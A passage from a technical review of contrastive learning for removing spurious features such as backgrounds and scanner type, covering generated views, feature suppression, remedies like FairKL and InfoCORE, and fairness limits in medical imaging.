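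Pairing also improved the prediction of breast density, the task that doctors care about. With 2,230 labelled mammograms and a frozen encoder, the ROC-AUC (a score that is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking) rose by 3 points on one rare scanner and by about 1 point on two others. The gains shrank as labels became plentiful, because a classifier with enough labels can learn a separate rule for each scanner. The approach also worked with DINO-v2, a training method that compares views without explicit negatives. Scanner type is a nuisance feature in this study, and the study did not plant a link between it and the diagnosis, so the results are better evidence that pairing can discard a nuisance feature than that it can break a strong shortcut.

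### New backgrounds for whole objects

Replacing a whole background takes more than StarGAN's small changes. Newer image models can do it, if someone says what to keep. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, built their views as follows:

1. A detector, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the object that matches the class label.
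2. A segmentation model, SAM, traces the object's outline inside the box.
3. A diffusion model, FLUX.1-Fill, repaints everything outside the outline according to a written prompt. Each image gets four new scenes.
4. The original object goes back on top, through a slightly shrunken and blurred outline that hides the seam.
5. The detector runs again, and the new image stays only if it still finds the object.

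Each positive pair shows one object in two of its generated scenes. The pair excludes the original photograph, so the two views do not differ in whether they are real or synthetic, which was a risk with the recoloured copies in the identifiability theorem. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain and a forest. Four of the six possible pairs of scenes combine water with land, so two thirds of them change the bias feature. The other third change only the type of water or land.

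Yadav and colleagues first train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for 10 epochs with the NT-Xent contrastive loss at temperature 0.2. They then discard the projection head and train the network on labels with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. In this second stage, they weight all groups equally for the first two epochs and train the early layers at a tenth of the classifier's learning rate to preserve what those layers learned during contrastive training.

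The table gives worst-group accuracy and shows which methods use group labels. GroupDRO needs the group of each training image, meaning its label and background. DFR retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network on a set with balanced groups. DaC (Decompose-and-Compose) combines the object from one training image with the rest of another.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
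|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | no | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | yes | yes | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | no | yes | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| DaC | no | yes | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues | yes | yes | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds and NICO++ the lead over the best rival is 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs, and the rivals need fewer labels. The 3.4-point lead on MetaShift is more interesting because every cat in the training set is indoors and every dog is outdoors. But the test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, all photographed with shelves, so 3.4 points is between seven and nine photographs.

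The NICO++ task barely tests whether a method removes a shortcut. The task is to tell foxes from wolves, and both animals appear in all four training backgrounds. By the published counts, a classifier that used only the background could reach 63% accuracy on the training set, while one that always answered "wolf" would reach 55%. The test set uses two new settings, autumn and dim light, so it measures how well a model classifies images from unfamiliar scenes.

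The full method reaches 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Accuracy fell to 89.6% without the contrastive stage, to 87.7% without the equal weighting of the first epochs, and to 85.8% without the slower learning rates for early layers. The contrastive stage therefore adds about 3 points, less than either of the two choices in the supervised stage. The run without the contrastive stage still used the generated images and GroupDRO, but it scored below the 91.6% that GroupDRO reached without generated images, so on this dataset the generated images helped only when they were used as pairs.

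That conclusion doesn't hold for every way of making the scenes. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a classifier with cross-entropy alone, without a contrastive loss. They marked which patches contained the bird in 287 Waterbirds images, a few hours' work at most for a person, and trained a small network to find the bird in the rest. Another network filled the hole that each bird left in its background. During the classifier's training, every bird appeared on one of these backgrounds, drawn at random.

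They also removed the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 33.4% for ordinary training, 27.6% for GroupDRO and 15.1% for DFR, since the remaining data had no examples that broke the link between bird and background. Background swapping reached 92.2% without group labels or a contrastive loss. Yadav and colleagues got almost the same result using both, with the exceptions still in the training set. On a new dataset of four kinds of vehicle in four settings, background swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%.

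Roder and Schweighofer train the classifier only on composites. Each background is drawn at random, so it carries almost no information about the bird, and the classification loss does not reward using it. CDvG keeps the original images in the classification loss, so the bias stays predictive. This suggests that the contrastive loss matters most when the transformation is imperfect or when biased originals stay in the training mix, but nobody has tested this by adding a contrastive term to the composites.

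The two papers are harder to compare because they used different validation rules. Roder and Schweighofer selected most models by plain validation accuracy, without group labels, and under that rule GroupDRO scored 82.2% with the full Waterbirds training set. Yadav and colleagues list 91.6% for GroupDRO with group labels in validation. Methods that use group labels probably get some of their advantage from using those labels to decide when to stop training.

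### Checking the views

A poor transformation can go unnoticed during training, so several groups test the images before using them. Roschewitz and colleagues used three checks. Effectiveness measures whether a generated mammogram has the intended scanner, according to a classifier trained on real ones. Reversibility measures how closely an image returns to the original after a change of scanner and back. Composition measures how well the generator reproduces an image when it changes nothing. The last two test whether the rest of the image is preserved, and they need no task labels.

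They applied the checks to three versions of a hierarchical variational autoencoder. This model stores everything about an image that the scanner label doesn't explain, then regenerates the image with a different scanner label.

| Generator | Effectiveness | What it did for the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one epoch | 49% | as good as ordinary SimCLR, or better |
| Trained for 20 epochs | 77% | better, mostly on rare scanners |
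| Trained for 20 epochs, then tuned with a scanner classifier | 96% | up to 4 more points on the rarest scanner |

All three versions preserved the rest of the image nearly perfectly, which may be why even the weakest did no harm. Effectiveness above about 80% brought little further benefit on most scanners. The tuning step can exaggerate attributes that were meant to stay the same, though softer classifier labels reduce this risk.

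These checks require knowing the scanner used for every training image. CDvG works without that information, so it has no direct way to test whether the translator found the right feature. Someone has to look at the translated images or label a small unbiased sample, as Jung and colleagues did for their bias and signal classifiers.

The detector that Yadav and colleagues use is a weaker filter than it seems. Their final Waterbirds training set has 23,780 images, five for each of the 4,756 originals, so the filter removed nothing. On NICO++, the final set has 8,326 images out of a possible 10,030. The detector only checks that an image still contains a bird or a fox. Keeping the bird's own pixels does more to protect the signal, and how well this works depends on the outline.

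Roder and Schweighofer tested how much the bird's outline matters by distorting the patch labels. Worst-group accuracy barely changed when they labeled every patch with at least one bird pixel as bird, but it dropped sharply when they labeled only patches that the bird filled completely. Leaving some background around the bird is therefore much less harmful than losing pieces of the bird. The quality of the filled-in background mattered little, since replacing the filling network with the average pixel value lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

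A classifier's decision on an edited image can also be a misleading guide to how useful the edit is for training. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) compared generators that edit an image to change a classifier's decision. On photographs of faces where blond hair correlates with gender, an earlier method, SCE, scored 96.5% on a measure of how often the edits flip the decision, while their own method, DiDAE, scored 58.9%. But retraining the classifier on DiDAE's edited images removed 35.5% of its remaining errors on balanced test data, compared with 23.4% for SCE's.

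Their reason is that some edits fool one classifier after another without meaning anything to a person. These edits score well on any test that uses classifiers, but they teach a network nothing about hair or gender. The same caution applies to the translated faces in BFFHQ. Jung and colleagues report that the biased classifier assigned these faces to the target class with high confidence, although people could tell they were not real photographs.

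DiDAE edits an image one feature at a time. It moves the image's representation in a pretrained model along a single direction, then uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into an image. A teacher, either a person or an unbiased classifier, checks whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it did, the image is discarded. If the edit changed only a spurious feature, the image joins the training set with its original label. A positive pair in contrastive training has to pass the same test, but Bender and colleagues use the images only as extra labelled examples.

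The teacher can save effort by judging a whole direction from a few before-and-after pictures. This worked just as well on a synthetic dataset of squares, but on the faces the share of errors removed fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because each direction mixed several features and a single judgment had to cover them all. The edits were even cruder on ImageNet photographs. For example, an edit along the direction for railway tracks often redrew the whole scene and sometimes removed the train.

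## When a shortcut survives because both views share it

A network can match two views of an image using any feature they share. If one shared feature is easy to learn and distinguishes the images in a batch, the network may learn little else, because that feature already lowers the loss. This failure to learn other useful features is called feature suppression. It matters for debiasing because an image translator rarely changes everything that correlates with the label, so the original and translated views may still share a shortcut.

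### Digits, photographs and random numbers

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured the effect by training SimCLR on three datasets they built so that an easy feature competes with a harder one.

For the first dataset, they added one MNIST digit to every ImageNet photograph, copying it to nine fixed positions before the random crops and colour changes. They varied how many distinct digit images the training set contained, because more photographs can be told apart by their digits when there are thousands of digits than when there are only a handful. An ordinary classifier trained on the object labels did about equally well regardless of the number of digits. With SimCLR, more distinct digits made the encoder's output better for naming the digit and much worse for naming the object. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head had almost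 no effect on this trade-off.

The second dataset puts two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide and the other ranges from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier identified the small digit from the encoder's output.

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
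| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network scores about 16.5% on the small digit, so at the higher temperature SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it once the other digit was three times as wide. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. The lower temperature delayed this failure to learn the small digit but didn't prevent it.

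In the third dataset, the easy feature is a random whole number, stored in binary in extra image channels and identical at every pixel. SimCLR's augmentations do not change these channels. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 random bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the photograph completely. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory of past negatives did not prevent this. In the same test on MNIST, a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was barely affected.

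A rough calculation shows why so few bits are enough. In a batch of 256 images, each view has 510 negatives, and a network that guesses has a loss of $\ln 511 \approx 6.2$. There are 32,768 possible 15-bit numbers, so the chance that another image in the batch has the same number is below 1%. A network that reads only the number can therefore reduce the loss to about 0.01, and using the photograph as well could lower it very little further. Ten equally common colours are a much weaker shortcut, because about 51 of the negatives would have the partner's colour and a network that reads only colour could not get below a loss of about 3.9.

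Larger batches make the matching harder, but Chen and colleagues found that the batch has to grow exponentially with the number of shared bits, so 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion images. Backgrounds and lighting in natural photographs vary far more finely than ten colours do, so they may behave more like the random number.

### Why a minimal loss permits suppression

A network can minimise the contrastive loss without learning every feature the views share, so a missed feature need not be the result of poor training. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They say an encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and distinguishes the feature if it maps different values to separate regions.

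In the simplest case, each image has two features, a hue and an orientation, and its embedding is a point on a circle. Both features are angles, and both views preserve them. The two are independent, and every angle is equally likely.

1. One encoder places each image at the angle of its hue. The two views of an image land on the same point, so alignment is perfect. The hues cover the circle evenly, so uniformity is perfect too.
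2. Another encoder places each image at the angle of its orientation and is perfect for the same reasons.
3. Both encoders therefore reach the lowest possible value of the loss with unlimited negatives. The first suppresses orientation and the second suppresses hue.

The proposition covers any number of independent features, each uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding. It is consistent with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, under which the best encoder keeps all the shared content. The encoder in that theorem has as many output dimensions as there are content variables, while an embedding on a circle can represent only one angle.

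Robinson and colleagues also found that a lower loss can go with a worse representation. They trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of images that combine ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss predicted colour better but shape and texture worse. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with pasted digits, those with a lower loss likewise predicted the digit, the easier feature, better and the object worse. Choosing among training runs by contrastive loss could therefore select the run that relies most on the shortcut.

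A larger embedding might seem to solve the problem by making room for everything. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, explain why it may not:

1. Take the best embedding with few dimensions, which has to drop some of the input.
2. Add zeros to the end of every embedding to make it longer. The dot products don't change, so the loss doesn't change either.
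3. The gradient along the new dimensions is zero, so training gets no immediate push to use them.
4. Beyond about 200 dimensions the best achievable loss hardly falls any further, so there is little to gain by using them.

The point in step 3 may be a saddle, and noise in training can move a network away from a saddle. The argument therefore shows that suppression can persist in a large embedding, but not how often it does. It did persist in their experiment on images that show a digit over an unrelated photograph, where a linear classifier correctly identified the digit from SimCLR's output 16.0% of the time with 512 dimensions and 15.8% with 1,024.

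Later experiments showed that the severity depends on the training method. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) added an MNIST digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel. After SimCLR training, a linear classifier identified the object in the photograph 10% of the time, which is chance. After training with MoCo-v2, which keeps a long queue of negatives from earlier batches, the classifier was right 77% of the time. Both methods learned the digit almost perfectly.

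Zhang and colleagues see the same failure in CLIP, OpenAI's model that matches images with captions. On a benchmark of similar-looking pictures, such as a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right, CLIP paired images and descriptions correctly only 20% of the time. Suppression may not be the only cause. Captions seldom mention which way a rabbit faces, so an image and its caption may not share that information.

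### A transformation that changes one bias out of several

Suppose each digit in Colored MNIST also has its own background texture, with 99% of images following the pattern, and the translator changes the colour but not the texture. Texture still identifies the partner, although colour no longer does, and it has ten equally common values, like the digit. An encoder that reads only texture therefore gets the same contrastive loss as one that reads only the digit, and which one the encoder learns depends on which is easier to learn.

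Once the encoder has learned texture, learning the digit as well gains it little. Texture already determines the digit in 99% of images, so also encoding the digit adds only about 0.08 nats to the information the views share. The classification loss doesn't help either, because texture predicts the label as well in the recoloured copies as in the originals. Recolouring would then lead the encoder to rely on texture instead of colour.

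This may partly explain why CDvG did so much worse on Biased MNIST, which has five biases, than on Colored MNIST. In BFFHQ, hair length could have the same role as the texture.

The direct solution is a transformation that also changes the second bias, but someone has to know about that bias first. Other remedies change the loss or the images that go into it. Choosing negatives by their bias value, pairing images across bias values and equalising distances all require a known or estimated bias label for each image. Altering embeddings, training in stages and adding a reconstruction task don't need bias labels, but they don't target any particular feature.

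### Negatives with the same bias value

A second result by Robinson and colleagues supports the first remedy. If an image, its partner and all its negatives have the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimises the loss with unlimited negatives suppresses that feature. For example, colour doesn't help an encoder match a red 3 to its partner when the partner and all the negatives are also red. Conditional contrastive learning applies this by drawing each image's negatives only from images with the same bias value.

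The method has a serious flaw on strongly biased data. In Colored MNIST, 99% of the red images are 3s, so the negatives of a red 3 would nearly all be other red 3s. The loss would then push the encoder to discard the digit along with the colour and tell images apart by handwriting. Recoloured copies fix much of this problem, because if half the views are copies in random colours, only 55% of the red views are 3s.

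A shortage of negatives causes another problem. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) encountered it in drug research, in *Removing Biases from Molecular Representations via Information Maximization*. Their encoders match a molecule's structure with the change it causes in cells, measured as gene expression or microscope images. The nuisance feature is the laboratory run, because each run distorts its results differently. A single run covers only a few hundred drugs.

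Their method, InfoCORE, keeps all the negatives but gives more weight to those that seem to come from the same run. For a molecule's representation $z_1$ from run $b_1$, with candidates $z'_1, \dots, z'_K$ of which the first is the true partner, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_1,z'_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i w_i\, e^{s(z_1,z'_i)}}, \qquad w_i = \alpha\,\hat p(b_1 \mid z_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p(b_1 \mid z'_i)$$

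Small classifiers, trained in alternation with the encoders, produce the estimates $\hat p$ of which run a representation comes from. At $\alpha = 1$ all candidates have equal weight and the loss behaves like ordinary InfoNCE. At lower values, a candidate gets more weight if its representation looks like one from run $b_1$. The weights become equal once the run can no longer be predicted from the representations.

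The test was to find the right molecule for a measured effect, either among all the held-out molecules or among those from the same run. The table shows how often the first choice was correct.

| Training method | Gene expression, all molecules | Gene expression, same run | Cell images, all molecules | Cell images, same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 5.96% | 12.23% | 7.23% | 13.20% |
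| Negatives from the same run only | 1.93% | 12.76% | 1.31% | 13.20% |
| InfoCORE | 6.39% | 14.03% | 6.93% | 13.26% |

Random choice would score about 0.03% among all molecules and 1.6% within a run. Using only negatives from the same run lowered accuracy across runs to a third or less of the ordinary figure. This comparison is a little unfair because that method could not use the large queue of negatives that the other two used. InfoCORE helped on gene expression but made almost no difference on cell images, which Wang and colleagues think suffer less from differences between runs.

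InfoCORE also reduced the gap in error rates between groups on UCI Adult, a census dataset, with race and gender as the features to remove. The gap, measured by equalised odds, was 20.7 points with the ordinary loss, 19.0 with negatives from the same group and 14.9 with InfoCORE. Accuracy was about 85% for all three.

### Positives with a different bias value

Hong and Yang's bias-contrastive learning changes the positives instead. It pairs a red 3 with 3s of other colours and includes the other red 3s in the denominator of the loss, so an encoder that groups images by colour has a high loss. The method needs bias labels as well as bias-conflicting examples.

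Images that don't follow the bias can be scarce. When 99.9% of 60,000 training images follow it, there are only 60 exceptions, and a batch of 256 images contains one about a quarter of the time. Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, re-ran bias-contrastive learning under these conditions on a version of MNIST in which the background colour is the bias. It scored 15.1%, compared with 11.8% for ordinary training. They left out the original method's colour changes and extra sampling of exceptions, so the full method would probably score higher.

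Cutting and pasting can produce the missing examples. CLAD, a method that Wang, Machiraju and colleagues (2022), in *CLAD*, designed for background bias, combines this with matched negatives:

1. An automatic tool, GrabCut, separates the object from the background in each training photograph.
2. The object goes onto a background from a randomly chosen other class. This composite is the positive partner of the original.
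3. The embedding of the composite also joins a queue for the class its background came from, so a dog pasted onto a fish background joins the fish queue.
4. A photograph of a dog draws its 32 negatives from the dog queue, which holds other objects on dog backgrounds.

The dog photograph's partner thus has a different background, while the negatives have a similar one, so relying on the background raises the loss. CLAD adds this contrastive loss to the classification loss on the original photographs. A variant, CLAD+, also classifies the composites. Neither needs separate bias labels, because the class label indicates what kind of background a photograph has.

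The tests used nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs. The last column shows how often the model named the original class when the object was missing. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 11%.

| Training method | Original photographs | Object on a random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, original photographs | 96.0% | 73.4% | 42.9% |
| Labels, random backgrounds | 88.4% | 86.7% | 12.8% |
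| CLAD | 95.9% | 87.5% | 31.3% |
| CLAD+ | 95.6% | 89.3% | 22.6% |

CLAD made the classifier much less sensitive to a change of background while barely lowering its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it did not remove the sensitivity entirely. Only the model trained purely on random backgrounds came close to doing so, and it lost 7.6 points on the original photographs. CLAD, like CDvG, keeps the originals in its classification loss, so the background still helps to predict the label during training.

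### Equal distances across bias values

Barbano and colleagues describe how an encoder can reach a low loss and still be biased. Given a red 3, a biased encoder may place other red 3s nearest, then green 3s, red 7s and green 7s. All the 3s are nearer than all the 7s, so a contrastive loss that uses class labels can be low. But the order within each class still depends on colour, and the groups can start to overlap on new data.

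Their remedy, FairKL, penalises this difference. For each image it takes the distances to images of the same class with the same bias value, which have mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the distances to images of the same class with a different value, with mean $\mu_{b'}$ and variance $\sigma_{b'}^2$. It treats both sets as bell curves and adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them to the loss. With $r = \sigma_b^2/\sigma_{b'}^2$ as the ratio of the two variances, the penalty is

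$$\frac{(\mu_b - \mu_{b'})^2}{2\sigma_{b'}^2} + \frac{r - 1 - \ln r}{2}$$

If the red 3s lie at an average distance of 0.2 from the anchor, the green 3s at 0.6, and both variances are 0.04, the FairKL penalty is 2. It falls to zero when both the means and the variances agree. An earlier method, EnD, compares only the means, so it would miss a case where red and green 3s have the same average distance but variances of 0.01 and 0.04. The FairKL penalty in that case is 0.32.

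The table gives accuracy on a test set with no link between digit and background colour. The columns show how many training images followed the bias.

| Training method | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss | 11.8% | 62.5% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| Contrastive loss with class labels | 33.2% | 73.9% | 83.7% | 91.2% |
| Bias-contrastive plus classification loss (re-run) | 15.1% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
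| EnD | 59.5% | 82.7% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Classification loss plus FairKL | 79.9% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| Contrastive loss plus FairKL | 90.5% | 96.2% | 97.0% | 97.9% |

The penalty accounts for most of the gain at the strongest bias, since adding it to the ordinary classification loss raises accuracy from 11.8% to 79.9%. At 99% bias, the bias-contrastive method does nearly as well as FairKL. The gains on harder data are smaller. FairKL reached 64.8% on BFFHQ, against 56.9% for ordinary training, and 33.3% against 23.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions. With 5% exceptions, it was slightly behind the best competing method.

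FairKL can use estimated bias values instead of bias labels. For nine classes of ImageNet photographs, where texture is the suspected bias, Barbano and colleagues trained a separate network designed to pick up local patterns such as texture, and used its output as a bias score. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, rose from 30.5% to 35.7%. This could help when recolouring leaves a texture in place, but only if someone suspects that texture matters and the data contains some exceptions to the link between texture and class.

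### Altering features in the embedding

The simplest remedies that don't need bias labels make the matching task harder. Robinson and colleagues found that lowering the temperature, or using negatives that look similar to the image, improved the representation of shape and texture on Trifeature but worsened that of colour. This trade-off is undesirable for general pretraining but goes in the right direction for a colour-biased dataset, though the method doesn't identify colour as the feature to suppress.

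Their method, implicit feature modification, aims to avoid this trade-off. It moves the partner's embedding away from the image by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and every negative towards the image by the same amount, which weakens whatever features the encoder currently uses to tell the partner from the negatives. In the formula, this only subtracts $\varepsilon/\tau$ from the partner's score and adds $\varepsilon/\tau$ to each negative's. The training loss is the average of the ordinary InfoNCE loss and this harder version.

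The effect is largest when the ordinary loss is already near zero. In the earlier example with two digits and two colours at temperature 0.1, an embedding with 30% of its weight on colour had a loss of 0.02. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the harder version of the loss is 0.13, so training can still reduce it by changing the embedding.

Robinson and colleagues reported that the method improved prediction of all three Trifeature features at each of three temperatures. Accuracy on a 100-class part of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On scans of lung patients, the $R^2$ for predicting a measure of lung function rose from 0.57 to 0.62. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method, accuracy on shape in Trifeature rose from 81% to 99%, but on the photographs joined with digits, accuracy on the photograph fell from 29% to 11%.

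### Training in stages

Zhang and colleagues train several encoders in turn. The first is an ordinary SimCLR encoder. They sort its outputs into clusters, which tend to follow the feature it has learned, and train a second encoder whose negatives all come from the same cluster as the anchor image. This is the matched-negatives method with clusters in place of bias labels. A third encoder uses only negatives that share the anchor's cluster in both earlier clusterings. The final representation concatenates the outputs of all the encoders.

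With three stages and five clusters per stage, accuracy on the photograph rose from 29% to 87%, while accuracy on the digit stayed at about 99%. With only two clusters per stage, the photograph stayed suppressed through stage 4, and then the next encoder suddenly learned it. Fine-tuning CLIP in this way raised its average score on the benchmark of similar pictures from 20.0% to 32.6%, but its score on direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%.

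The method has two drawbacks for removing a bias. The joined representation includes the first encoder's output, so a classifier can still use the shortcut. In a strongly biased dataset, a cluster of red images is also a cluster of 3s, so the second encoder may learn handwriting instead of the digit.

### Adding a second task

A reconstruction task penalises an encoder for dropping any part of the input. Li and colleagues hide patches of each image and train a decoder to fill them in from the encoder's output. The loss is

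$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

They train on reconstruction alone first and then on both terms together. On images of digits over unrelated photographs, accuracy on the digit rose from 14.9% with SimCLR to 88.3%, while accuracy on the background object stayed about the same, at 46.5% against 47.3%. The method also made training less dependent on well-chosen image changes. With random cropping as the only change, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by 27.6 points, while the combined method's dropped by 6.9.

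Reconstruction preserves a signal that would otherwise disappear, but it preserves the bias equally well. An encoder that has to fill in the missing parts of a red 3 must represent its colour. In debiasing, the reconstruction loss therefore works against the contrastive loss on recoloured copies, and a classifier using the encoder's features could again use colour.

Another way to add a task is to specify in advance what the representation must contain. Reynolds, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) did this for brain scans in *A Cautionary Tale of Self-Supervised Learning for Imaging Biomarkers*. Doctors already have useful measurements from these scans, including the thickness of the cortex and the volume of deeper regions. The researchers trained four standard self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, on scans from about 32,000 people and tested them on 2,431 others from an Alzheimer's study.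 The established measurements beat all four methods on every task except predicting age.

Their alternative is a residual contrastive loss. Let $A$ hold the known measurements for a batch of scans, with one row per scan, and let $H$ hold the embeddings. $P_H A$ is the best linear prediction of the measurements from the embeddings, and $P_A H$ is the best linear prediction of the embeddings from the measurements. The loss is

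$$\lVert A - P_H A \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(H - P_A H)$$

The first term makes the embeddings contain the measurements. The second applies the contrastive loss only to the part of the embeddings that the measurements can't predict, so the encoder can't reduce this loss with the known features and has to learn other features.

This representation did better than the measurements alone at predicting age, separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people and from people with mild impairment, predicting who would develop the disease within two or three years, and detecting amyloid, a protein linked to the disease. It did slightly worse at separating mild impairment from normal ageing, and there was no significant difference for predictions five years ahead. The reported p-values, mostly below 0.0001, make the differences look more certain than they are, because they come from comparing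 1,000 overlapping resamples of the same patients, which can make even a small difference look significant.

The known features in this study are useful signal, so the results don't show that the loss removes a bias. One could adapt the loss for that purpose by putting the bias labels in $A$, dropping the first term and keeping only the residual. If $A$ records which of ten colours each digit has, the residual is each embedding minus the average embedding of the images in the batch with the same colour. For a red 3 in the original Colored MNIST images, that average comes almost entirely from 3s, so subtracting it would also remove much of the information about the digit. Including recoloured copies in the batch would preserve more of that information, because the red images would then show every digit.

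## When the loss removes signal as well as bias

A shortcut survives contrastive training when both views share it. The loss also pushes the encoder to drop whatever the views don't share, even if the task needs it. This can happen when a bias transformation damages the signal or changes a feature that turns out to matter.

### Edits that change the signal

An image editor tends to change attributes together if they usually occur together in its training data. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, trained a diffusion model to edit photographs of celebrities. In early experiments, changing a person's smile sometimes also removed their hair or glasses. The researchers reduced this by giving the model four more attributes (male, bald, wearing lipstick, wearing a hat) and holding them constant during the edit. This fix requires knowing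 which attributes interfere and having labels for them.

Some attributes can't stay constant when another is edited because they depend on it. Smiling opens the mouth, so Rasal and colleagues changed both. If smiling were the bias and the task were to detect an open mouth, a realistic edit of the bias would also change the correct answer.

They also changed the slant of handwritten digits in a dataset where slant depends on the digit, then used a classifier to check whether the digit had stayed the same. The classifier recognised the original digit in 90.0% of images edited with VCI, an earlier method, and in 96.6% of those edited with one version of their own model. Adding strong guidance, which amplifies the model's input attributes, including the digit, raised this to 99.8%. But guidance made other details less faithful. When they edited an image and then reversed the edit, the pixel error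 rose from 0.027 to 0.053.

CDvG's translator can fail in a more basic way, because it recolours digits only if its training data is biased. Without the bias, it would have to turn 3s into 7s, as its designers originally intended. Jung and colleagues say their method is limited when most examples are bias-conflicting, but they didn't test a translator trained on such data. With up to 5% bias-conflicting examples, CDvG's accuracy on Colored MNIST stayed at about 96% or above, so the translator was evidently still changing the colour.

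If the translator changed the digit, the partner's digit would be independent of the original's, because CDvG picks the target class at random, while the colour could stay the same. The earlier calculation with ten digits and ten colours would then apply with the roles reversed, and the contrastive loss would be lowest for an embedding that ignores the digit. The classification loss would be affected less. Among the training images that look like a 7, 55% would have the label 7 and each other label would have 5%, so 7 would still be the best guess.

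### A nuisance for one task, signal for another

Colour misleads a digit classifier trained on Colored MNIST, but it helps distinguish many species of flowers and birds. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured what an encoder loses when it is trained to ignore such a feature. They trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, then trained a linear classifier to predict which of four orientations an image had.

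The rotation classifier was right 61.1% of the time after training with ordinary views, but only 43.3% of the time when the views included random rotations, compared with 25% for guessing. Object recognition accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Applying the same rotation to both views raised rotation accuracy only slightly, to 45.5%, and lowered object recognition further, to 78.1%.

In medicine, the feature to remove may be the patient's sex or ethnicity. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so an encoder that hides sex completely also has to hide some of what predicts the disease. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, connect this to a known lower limit on errors. Suppose the representation has the same distribution in two groups, and a classifier sees only the representation. It then gives a positive prediction to the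 same share $q$ of each group. If the disease affects a share $\pi_0$ of one group and $\pi_1$ of the other, the error rates are at least $|q-\pi_0|$ and $|q-\pi_1|$. Adding them gives

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

If the loss removes all information about group, and the disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of the other, the classifier's error rates in the two groups add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are.

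A weaker requirement is that, among people with the same label, the representation has the same distribution in both groups. This allows the disease to be more common in one group. Parikh and colleagues compared the two requirements on tabular personal and community data, using a method based on invertible networks instead of contrastive pairs. The table gives the ROC-AUC, with the gap in error rates between groups (equalised odds) in brackets.

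| Dataset | Ordinary training | Same distribution in both groups | Same distribution within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 (0.28) | 0.79 (0.40) | 0.86 (0.08) |
| Dutch | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.31) | 0.89 (0.03) |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 (0.20) | 0.67 (0.28) | 0.85 (0.28) |

Hiding the group completely made predictions worse on all three datasets and widened the gap in error rates. Matching the groups within each class reduced accuracy only slightly and narrowed the gap on two of the three. But if one group's patients tend to be more severely ill, matching the groups within the class "ill" gives the same representation to patients whose illness differs in severity.

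Contrastive pairs don't by themselves require that the bias attribute be unpredictable from the representation. If a transformation changes only the apparent sex of a patient in a scan, the disease remains and can still be more common in one sex. A classifier could then predict sex better than chance from a representation that encodes only the disease. Someone who mistook this for leftover bias and strengthened the loss until the prediction failed would remove the information about the disease.

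The pairs are also hard to make. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, warn that it is difficult to define what a patient's scan would look like if a demographic attribute were different. Heart size, for example, differs on average between men and women and also matters for diagnosing an enlarged heart.

### What only one view contains

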